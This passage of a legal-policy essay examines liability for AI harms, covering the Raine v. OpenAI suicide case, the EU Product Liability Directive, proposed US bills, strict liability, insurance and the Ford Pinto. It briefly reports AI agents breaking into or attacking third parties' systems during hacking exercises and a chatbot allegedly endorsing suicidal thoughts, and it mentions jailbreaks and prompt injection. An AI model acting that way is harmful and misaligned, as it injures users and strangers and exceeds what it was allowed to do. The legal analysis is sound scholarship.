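The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

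The complaint also points to an alternative design. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a similar safeguard was impractical. It could still argue that cutting off a person in distress may do harm, which is a serious objection to a filter that only blocks.

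On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post titled *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

An average failure rate can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose 99% of messages are in short conversations, where one in ten million gets a harmful answer, and 1% are in long ones, where one in 100,000 does. The average is about one in five million, but a message in a long conversation is 100 times as likely to get a harmful answer as one in a short conversation. People in distress may be especially likely to have long conversations. A plaintiff would therefore ask how OpenAI designed its product to handle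 long conversations, and whether it could have added breaks, fresh safety checks or a handover to a person.

The admission also supports a failure-to-warn claim, since OpenAI knew something specific that a parent would want to know. But the post appeared after the boy's death, so it only shows what the company had learned by August 2025. The parents would still need evidence of what it knew, or should have known, while their son was using ChatGPT.

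*Raine* is unresolved. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

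Other cases may produce an answer sooner. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to halt a separate lawsuit over the suicide of a man who had killed his mother. That suit also includes a strict liability claim. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in one week in October.

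### The European Union's new rules

The EU has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still arguing about. Its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or as an online service. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude some open-weight models.

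The directive's preamble says, however, that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its column had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot is software, but if it gave the same advice, its developer could still argue that the harm came from information. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong answer is a fault in the software or false content.

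The directive uses one general test where US law has three. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The claimant does not have to propose a better design. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, its ability to keep learning after release, and the needs of its intended users. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts consider any failure to do so. This could matter to a company that sells safety filters.

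Under the previous directive, the Court of Justice found that a failure rate can be evidence of a defect. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), it held that a pacemaker could be defective if it belonged to a series with a potential defect, even if nobody had shown that particular device to be faulty. Patients depend on pacemakers to stay alive, so they are entitled to expect very high safety. By the same reasoning, one failure in a million might be acceptable in a chatbot that suggests recipes but not in one that advises on drug doses.

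Claimants also get help with proof. A court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The company does not disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the harm, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut each presumption. For rare failures, the most important rule could be the one that presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction. If a court considers a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide an obvious malfunction, one such answer would create the presumption, and the developer would have to show that its system was still as safe as people are entitled to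 expect.

A company's responsibility also lasts longer than it did under the 1985 directive, when courts judged a product mainly by its condition when it went on sale. A manufacturer that keeps control of its software can now be liable for a defect caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary safety update. The developer of an online AI service keeps this control after release. If a new jailbreak appears months later and the developer does not fix it, the service may become defective even though it was safe enough at launch. Releasing a better model later does not by itself make the older one defective.

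The directive keeps a defence under which a company is not liable for a defect if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, at release and for as long as the company controlled the product, did not allow anyone to find it. That knowledge includes published research, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defence might cover an entirely new kind of failure, but it would be very hard to use for one the developer had already measured, even if nobody could predict which request would trigger it. Countries may restrict the defence, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 directive.

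Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. Someone like MacIsaac, whose reputation was harmed, would need a different law, such as the one the German court applied to Google. If a hacker exploits a defect, the company still owes the victim full compensation, so successful prompt injections could be expensive for developers.

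EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. This matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

### What the AI LEAD Act would change

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. Its main rule on design follows the third *Restatement* and would require a claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The claimant would not have to show an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results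 from a defect. Product liability law already has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine, which Ramakrishnan wants to bring into negligence law.

The bill has a separate rule that might apply to the last ten failures. A developer would be strictly liable, however careful it was, for harm from a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse. Common jailbreaks are foreseeable misuse, so the rule might cover them. But the bill does not define a defective condition, and for a developer with a low residual failure rate, this is probably its most important open question. A developer with every reasonable safeguard would still win if courts borrowed the test for design defects, but it would lose if they decided that a dangerous failure is itself a defective condition.

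The bill also covers financial, reputational and emotional harm, much of which negligence law leaves out. A developer would not have to warn about a risk that is obvious to users, but courts would presume that no risk is obvious to anyone under 18. The rules would apply to every lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

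### Dividing liability between developer and deployer

Many people use a model through another company's product, and each company may blame the other when it fails. A deployer is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the chatbot itself. In a Canadian case Schneier describes, Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and it lost the case.

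Component suppliers can be liable too. In *Garcia*, Google had not made or distributed the app, but the district court allowed a claim against it as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and played a substantial part in building it into the product. The same theory could apply to a developer whose model another company puts in an app.

The proposed American laws and the EU directive divide responsibility differently. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

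| Question | AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Tsalidis's model bill (proposed) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is a deployer liable? | If it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or if the developer cannot be made to pay | If its acts or omissions were a proximate cause of harm from a defective model | If it sells the system under its own brand or substantially modifies it, and in some other cases |
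| What if both are liable? | Joint and several liability, but for the portion each one caused | Joint and several liability for the harm | Joint and several liability for the harm |
| What can contracts change? | A developer cannot waive a deployer's rights or unreasonably limit liability | Nobody can agree to cover the developer's liability | Companies can divide the cost, but cannot limit what they owe the victim |

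The AI LEAD Act's wording on shared liability is confusing, because joint and several liability normally means each company owes the whole amount, not just its own portion. The bill is clearer when only the developer is at fault. A court would then dismiss the deployer from the case, provided the developer is also a defendant and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable instead and can try to recover the money later.

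Suppose a pharmacy sells a drug-advice assistant under its own brand, built on another company's model. The developer offers an optional check that sends doubtful answers to a pharmacist, but the pharmacy switches it off to save money. A customer follows a dangerous answer and is hospitalised. Under the AI LEAD Act, switching off the check probably would not count as a substantial modification, because the developer had authorised it. The customer would have to either prove that the developer's design was defective, perhaps because it let customers turn the check off, or sue the pharmacy for negligence under state law. Under the EU directive, the pharmacy would count as a manufacturer because it sells the assistant under its own brand, and the customer could claim full compensation from the pharmacy if the assistant was defective.

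## Should developers pay for harm that reasonable care cannot prevent?

In the earlier example, ten harmful failures a year remained after the developer had installed every safeguard worth its price, and the victims lost about $4 million. They cannot recover those losses under negligence law because the developer took reasonable care, and a design defect claim usually fails for the same reason. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway. US courts already apply it to a few dangerous activities. The standard example is blasting, where a demolition company must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it took every precaution.

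### Two tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a rail car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the railway wanted the company that shipped the chemical to pay for the clean-up without proof of fault. Judge Richard Posner refused because carelessness seemed to have caused the leak, and negligence law can deal with carelessness. He reasoned that strict liability is for accidents that care cannot prevent, where the useful response is to move, change or reduce the activity.

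Many courts use the six factors in section 520 of the second *Restatement of Torts*. Judges weigh them together, and no single factor is decisive.

| Factor | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm to people or property | Low for a single ordinary request; unknown for the most dangerous uses |
| A likelihood that the harm will be great | Usually not, but a pathogen or an attack on a power grid could do enormous harm |
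| Inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care | Well supported by tests of safeguards |
| The extent to which the activity is not in common use | Weak, because so many people and businesses use AI |
| Inappropriateness of the activity to the place | Hard to apply to an online service, though it might fit a hacking exercise with an open internet connection |
| The extent to which the danger outweighs the value to the community | Disputed |

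The third *Restatement* (2010) replaced these factors with a shorter test in section 20. To show that an activity is abnormally dangerous, a plaintiff must show that it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it is not in common use. The activity's value to the community is no longer a separate factor.

Under either test, the developer would pay only for the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm over two miles away, and they killed their kittens. The farmer lost his strict liability claim because what makes blasting dangerous is flying debris and violent vibration. If a court held a developer strictly liable because its model could help someone make a pathogen, a customer whose agent booked the wrong hotel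 could not rely on that ruling. Both tests also exclude purely financial loss, so the company whose database Claude Mythos 5 entered would probably still have no claim for the cost of its investigation.

### What a residual failure rate proves

A failure rate above zero supports one of the six factors and part of the third *Restatement*'s first requirement, but it does not make the risk highly significant. Careful drivers kill people every year, and courts still apply negligence to driving. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) observes that AI decision-making is inherently imperfect, "like that of humans", so wider use inevitably brings some harm. Most useful activities also bring some harm as they spread. A court would also need to know how much harm each failure does, and few published failure rates include that.

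The evidence on AI fits the third *Restatement* badly for another reason. The best-documented failures of good safeguards are jailbreaks, which lead to harm because someone sets out to misuse the model. Under the *Restatement* test, the risk must remain even when everyone takes reasonable care, and a person who deliberately misuses a model is not doing so. Courts have used similar reasoning to reject strict liability for companies that sell handguns, since the danger comes from what buyers do with them.

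The 2026 break-ins are also weak evidence, even though no criminal was involved. Anthropic could have prevented its four incidents by checking an internet connection, so by Posner's reasoning negligence law should cover them. A stronger case would involve an agent that does serious physical damage in ordinary use despite every affordable safeguard. Researchers have shown in simulations that such failures are possible, but not how often to expect them.

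Common use is a further obstacle. People send ChatGPT billions of messages a day, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes banks, retailers and airlines using AI agents in a growing range of operations. A plaintiff could answer that the activity in question is training and releasing the most capable models, which only a handful of companies do. The third *Restatement*'s comments on electricity weaken this answer. They treat running power lines as a common activity because the lines reach nearly every home, even though only one company may run them in a town.

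The plaintiff would do better to define the activity narrowly, as letting a model without its usual filters attack targets over a live internet connection. That is uncommon, unlike running a chatbot, and it is riskier, although reasonable care could remove more of the risk.

The answer may change as the technology does. In the 1920s and 1930s, many US states made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. Many later dropped the rule as flying became safer and more common. AI has become common before anyone has shown it to be comparably safe, so its wide use is a reason against strict liability, while its unproven safety is a reason for it.

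Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). That seems right for AI in general, so a new statute is the more likely route to strict liability.

### What strict liability would add

Ramakrishnan cites two scholars who support strict liability. Renee Henson defends it for catastrophic harm caused by AI models. Gabriel Weil, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, combines it with punitive damages and notes that general-purpose models might face a stricter standard than narrow ones. Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, although he praised the existing common law as flexible enough for new situations.

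The simplest argument for making developers pay is fairness. The developer earns money from the system and knows that some failures will remain. If an agent damages a stranger's computer, the stranger has gained nothing from the system and could not have prevented the failure. Customers have a weaker claim because they share in the benefit, but the developer can still spread their losses across all customers through its prices, as a bottler does with losses from the rare flawed bottle.

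Strict liability would not necessarily reduce the number of failures straight away. In the earlier example, a further layer would cost $8 million a year and prevent $3 million of harm. A strictly liable developer would find it cheaper to compensate the victims than to add the layer, so the ten failures would still happen.

The difference appears when someone could invent a better safeguard. Suppose research would cut the price of that further layer to $2 million. The table shows what the developer would pay each year for safeguards and damages, excluding the cost of the research.

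| Rule | Before the cheaper layer exists | After it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $5 million for the monitor | $7 million for both safeguards |
| Strict liability | $5 million for the monitor and $4 million in damages | $7 million for both safeguards and $1 million in damages |

The invention costs the developer an extra $2 million a year under negligence, because omitting the layer would now be careless, but saves it $1 million under strict liability. Negligence therefore gives the developer a financial reason not to look for better safeguards, although competition and reputation may outweigh it.

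Strict liability also encourages precautions that no court would think to require. A negligence plaintiff can hardly point to a missing precaution that nobody outside the company knows about. For example, a lawyer would have struggled to propose the training exercises that reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning. A company that pays for every covered failure has a reason to find such methods itself.

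Finally, strict liability makes a developer consider how widely to deploy. Suppose offering its agent to a new group of customers would bring in $3 million a year in profit but cause $4 million a year in harm despite reasonable care. Under negligence, the developer would keep the profit and others would bear the harm. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would lose $1 million a year, so it would stay out of that market, raise its price or wait for better safeguards.

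### Benefits that developers do not capture

The same example shows why Ramakrishnan wants courts to consider benefits that go to people other than the developer. If the new customers gain $500,000 beyond what they pay, the total benefit of the wider use is $3.5 million, which is less than the $4 million of harm, so the developer should stay out. If they gain $5 million, the total benefit is $8 million, and staying out would make people worse off overall.

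The developer could often solve this problem by charging more. Customers who gain $5 million would rather pay another $2 million than lose the agent, and the developer would then have enough to cover the harm. This works less well when the benefit goes to people who never deal with the developer. For example, a laboratory might use a model to find a drug, but the developer cannot charge the patients who benefit from it. Developers of open-weight models capture even less of the benefit, because people can download the models for free.

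Developers don't capture all the benefits of their AI, which is a real objection to strict liability, but the
 same problem arises in other industries. A contractor who blasts a road through a hillside has to pay for the damage, even though the drivers who benefit from the road pay the contractor nothing. If a government thinks strict liability would deprive the public of useful AI, it could subsidise those uses and still have developers compensate victims. But deciding which uses to subsidise is hard for a general-purpose technology.

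The objection is stronger when people misuse a model deliberately. If developers had to pay for every crime in which a model played some part, they might remove abilities that do far more good than harm. Telephone companies do not have to pay for every fraud committed by phone.

But criminals often cannot be found or cannot pay. In a statement to US senators, Mackenzie Arnold (2023) warned that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse of AI, and that courts may respond slowly because they can deal only with the cases before them. As with the duty of care in negligence, the argument for making developers pay is strongest for abilities, such as helping to produce a pathogen, that they can withhold with less loss to everyone else.

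Ramakrishnan treats activity levels as a separate issue in choosing between the rules. Deploying less makes the public safer only if the use does not move elsewhere. If strict liability applied to one careful American developer but could not reach a foreign company that publishes its model weights, some customers and most attackers would probably switch to the foreign model, and the number of failures could rise.

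### When the damage exceeds what the company can pay

A company can't pay more than it has. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the developer could pay only $10 billion, the other $990 billion gives it no financial reason to take care. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it affects strict liability more than one might expect.

Suppose the chance of that catastrophe is one in 1,000 each year, and a precaution costing $8 million a year would halve it. The precaution is clearly worth its cost to society, because it prevents an average of $500 million of harm a year, but the developer's calculation is different.

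| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | What the developer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million a year | $5 million a year | $5 million |
| Negligence | $10 million a year | Nothing | $10 million |

A strictly liable developer would not spend $8 million on a precaution that saves it $5 million, but a developer under a negligence rule would, because it owes nothing if it takes reasonable care. This is probably the most surprising argument for negligence, and Ramakrishnan raises bankruptcy as one of the problems with strict liability. But the advantage depends on the court knowing about the precaution and recognising that leaving it out was careless. If the court would miss it, the developer saves nothing under negligence by taking the precaution, whereas strict liability still gives it a $5 million incentive.

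Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation, so that developers pay in advance for a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure. In the example, the expected loss without the precaution is $1 billion a year. If the same weakness also causes five small incidents a year, a court could add $200 million to the damages in each. The developer would then bear the full expected cost of the danger and have good reason to spend $8 million to halve it.

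The proposal works only if the small incidents and the catastrophe share a cause. Otherwise a developer could eliminate the incidents, avoid the punitive damages and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. The proposal also requires an estimate of the one-in-1,000 chance, which no existing test can measure.

Existing law is another barrier. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, not for harm despite reasonable care. And in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation. If each small incident did $400,000 of harm, the extra $200 million would be 500 times the compensation. A legislature could change the conduct requirement but not the constitutional limit.

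### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for US states that declares the development, training and release of a frontier AI model an abnormally dangerous activity. Its findings include an "inability to eliminate that risk through reasonable care". If a legislature adopted the bill, a plaintiff would not have to persuade a judge, under the *Restatement* tests, that AI is uncommon or that its dangers outweigh its value.

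The bill applies to developers that have used more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in a training run, a figure that each state could change. They would be strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

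A single event can meet the thresholds for deaths and injuries, but so can harm that accumulates over 12 months across all of a developer's models, which makes the bill broader than its name suggests. If a developer's service handled 2.5 billion messages a day, one death for every nine billion messages would add up to about 100 deaths a year. By the $3/n$ rule, the developer would need about 27 billion representative tests with no deaths to show that its rate was below that level. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model caused each death, which could be very hard when the victim had other reasons for distress.

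A fixed threshold also makes each family's claim depend on how many others were harmed. The families of 99 people killed would have no claim under the act, while one more death could make the developer strictly liable to the families of all 100. A family might not know whether it had a claim until others had proved their own cases. The ten victims in the worked example would get nothing, because $4 million of property damage is far below the $1 billion threshold.

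Victims of smaller accidents may be able to get around the thresholds by arguing that ordinary strict liability applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary published in July, describes frontier AI development as ultra-hazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm. But the bill itself classifies the activity as abnormally dangerous under the state's common law without that limit, and another clause preserves common-law claims. A legislature that wanted to confine the rule to catastrophes would need to state the limit more clearly.

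The summary gives two reasons for strict liability. The first is that the most powerful AI companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care. This is mainly a complaint about how well courts enforce negligence law, and better access to evidence might answer it. The second is that a high risk remains even with safeguards in place, and only this reason explains why a careful developer should pay.

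All frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable. A company that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative for five years. Companies and people who use the model would be exempt from liability under the act unless a frontier developer controls them, but they could still face other claims.

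The exemption makes it easier to tell whom to sue, but it may put too much of the cost on developers. A deployer that switches off a safeguard can contribute as much to an accident as the company that built the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but those hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Under the ARCH Act, a developer could seek contributions only from other developers.

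The bill also does nothing to ensure that liable developers can pay for the disasters it addresses, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem in place. It does not require insurance, create a compensation fund or provide for punitive damages based on uninsurable risk.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, on October 7, 2026. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

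Trahan's draft starts from an agent's conduct, unlike the ARCH Act, which starts from the size of a disaster. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. The company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked is one such third party.

The bill's effect depends largely on whether the final version covers the financial losses that negligence law mostly leaves out. Congress would also have to decide when an agent counts as the cause of harm if a person gave it a bad instruction or deliberately used it to harm someone. The bill is still a discussion draft, an early version released for comment, so its sponsors may change any of this.

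The Hawley–Murphy bill would make developers liable only if they lacked reasonable safeguards. The two proposals would treat a careless developer in much the same way, but the choice between them could decide whether victims of a careful developer's system receive compensation.

### How insurers could price an unknown failure rate

Strict liability is easier for a company to bear if it can buy insurance, but some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest lets an insurer refuse to pay for bodily injury or property damage arising from generative AI under a general business policy. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for some management and professional liability policies.

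Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. This kind of cover suits tools whose failure rate can be measured, because the insurer and the customer can agree on an expected rate. But a policy that pays only when performance falls below the agreed level would not cover the failures both sides expected.

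An insurer can set a premium without knowing the exact failure rate. Suppose a developer has run a million representative tests without a serious failure, handles a billion requests a year, and would owe an average of $10,000 for each failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is three per million requests, or 3,000 failures a year, so expected annual claims are between zero and about $30 million. An insurer could charge near the top of that range in the first year and lower the premium as the record improves. It could also cap the total payout or make the developer bear the first few million dollars of losses.

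Shared failures are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and it will get more than 20 in fewer than one year out of 500. If all the businesses use the same model and fail together when a new jailbreak defeats it, the insurer will owe nothing in most years but $1 billion about once a century. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but only an insurer with a very large reserve could survive the second.

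This is the common-cause problem that nuclear engineers face with backup generators. An insurer can reduce it by covering businesses that use different models, though models from different companies also share errors. The insurer can also limit its total coverage for any one model.

Insurance can improve safety if the premium depends on the developer's safeguards. An insurer might charge less when a developer monitors its agents live, or refuse to cover hacking exercises until someone has checked the internet connection. But if every developer pays the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for each failure. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, which would guarantee victims some money but also give insurers considerable influence over which models reach the market.

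### Compensation funds for nuclear power and vaccines

Nuclear power poses a similar problem, since a very rare accident could bankrupt the company responsible. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large US reactor must carry as much private insurance as the market offers, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together these provide about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether and how to compensate victims.

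A scheme for AI like the nuclear industry's would require every frontier developer to contribute after a disaster at any one of them. This would provide more money than one company could, and it would give developers a reason to care about their competitors' safeguards. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each contribution would have to be much larger to raise the same amount. A careful company might also object to paying for the failures of a rival whose safeguards it cannot inspect. A regulator licenses and inspects every nuclear plant, and insurers would find AI much easier to cover if it had a similar regulator.

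The US vaccine programme deals with smaller and more frequent injuries. Lawsuits in the 1980s drove several manufacturers out of the market, and Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates people without proof of fault. The money comes from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. People do not have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury if the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination. In return, manufacturers receive strong protection from lawsuits, and the fund pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering.

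This model fits the last ten victims better than the ARCH Act does. If the developer handled a billion requests a year, a levy of 0.4 cents per request would cover the victims' $4 million of losses. The fund could pay them without a trial, and a developer that had omitted a reasonable safeguard could still be sued separately. A government could also combine approaches, for instance by requiring insurance for ordinary claims and using a shared fund for catastrophes. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025), on harm from AI agents, calls for more research on how to combine them.

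An official list of injuries would be much harder to write for AI than for vaccines. Doctors can study how often a particular reaction follows a particular vaccine, but a model can contribute to a suicide, a poisoning or a computer failure in many different ways, and all of these harms have other common causes. A fund would pay for harm that AI did not cause if its rules were loose, and would bring back the disputes it was supposed to avoid if they were strict.

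A flat levy also charges a careful developer as much per request as a careless one. Vaccine makers pay the same tax whatever their safety record, but the Food and Drug Administration examines their products before sale. Without an equivalent check on AI, the levy should probably rise with each developer's failure rate. That would reward developers for better safeguards, but also for finding fewer of their own failures.

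## Does measuring a failure rate help or hurt a developer in court?

Like a levy on measured failures, lawsuits can discourage a developer from testing. Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a victim's lawyer will usually see the developer's internal test results. Suppose a developer had measured 40 harmful failures a year before the injury. The lawyer could use that figure in several ways:

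- **Negligence:** The figure supplies the probability a court needs to judge whether a safeguard was worth its price. The developer can no longer argue that it did not know of the risk.
- **Failure to warn:** The developer knew something specific that it could have told its customers.
- **Causation:** If the model did the same kind of harm in a test, it is easier to blame the model for the victim's injury.
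- **Punitive damages:** Releasing a product despite a known danger can count as reckless.

The developer can use the same documents in its defense. If it found the 40 failures, installed a monitor, retested and found ten, it has strong evidence of reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, the parents in *Raine* allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, while OpenAI cites in its answer "thorough testing" that GPT-4o passed. A developer that had run no tests could not make that argument. But passing helps only if the tests covered the relevant danger, which in *Raine* includes very long conversations.

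### The Ford Pinto

The best-known example of damaging test results comes from a lawsuit over the Ford Pinto. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal set out the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, as appeal courts do after a jury verdict.

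Ford had crash-tested the design, and the fuel tank had failed at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made it safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour, slightly above the estimated speed of the crash. The test results had reached the executives who approved production. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

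The tests hurt Ford because it sold the car without fixing the problems they revealed. The California Court of Appeal noted that the standard of care for engineers was to redesign a prototype that failed and test it again. If Ford had never run the tests, the plaintiffs could still have pointed to safer tank positions in other small cars, but their evidence for punitive damages would have been much weaker.

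Test results do not always reach the jury. In Ford's later criminal trial over another Pinto crash, the company persuaded the judge to exclude its own tests of pre-1973 cars. *Is Pinto a Criminal?* (Regulation, 1980) calls this victory "questionable". An AI developer might argue that a failure rate for last year's model is irrelevant to this year's. That argument would be weak if both models used the same safeguards.

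The case is now better known for a different document, an internal Ford memo that put a price on human lives. In the figures from Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), Ford compared a change costing $11 per vehicle, or $137 million in total, with benefits of $49.5 million, which included preventing 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas Grimshaw's case involved a rear-end collision.

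Ford also set the value of a death too low. W. Kip Viscusi (2015) explains in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that Ford took its $200,000 figure from typical court awards, which mainly replace the dead person's income. He recommends using the amount people accept in return for a small risk. If workers receive an extra $910 a year for a one-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them receive $9.1 million for one expected death. Ford's change would have been worth its cost at about $690,000 per death, and $9.1 million is well above that even after adjusting for inflation since the 1970s. An AI developer would repeat Ford's mistake if it valued harm at what it had paid in past settlements.

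A 1973 General Motors memo valued the prevention of fatal fuel fires at $2.20 per new car. Plaintiffs later said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Using a more realistic value for each life, Viscusi puts the benefit at $77 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which a judge later cut to about $1.1 billion.

### How mock jurors reacted

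Jurors in these cases may have been punishing bad analysis, or they may punish any company that weighs lives against money. Viscusi tested this in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) with 489 people eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system, for $400 per car or $40 million in total. The company did not make the change, people died, and a court awarded their families $800,000 in compensation. Participants then decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. Different groups read different accounts of the company's analysis, and a follow-up study with 206 people added two more accounts.

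| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that the company ignored (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

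The more careful analysis led to the largest awards. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's value for a life as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. Explaining the purpose of the analysis seemed to help. But each group in the follow-up study had only about 100 people, so the fall to 76% could be due to chance.

The experiment does not show that a company is better off not measuring its failures. Every company in it left the danger in place, so participants never judged one that measured a problem and fixed it, and 85% wanted to punish even the company that had done no analysis. Participants may also have been right to fault the design. Changing it would have cost $4 million per life saved, which is more than the regulator's value of $3 million per life but less than the $7 million that Viscusi now gives as the typical estimate from that period. By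 Viscusi's figure, the company would have been careless not to make the change, although punitive damages require more than carelessness.

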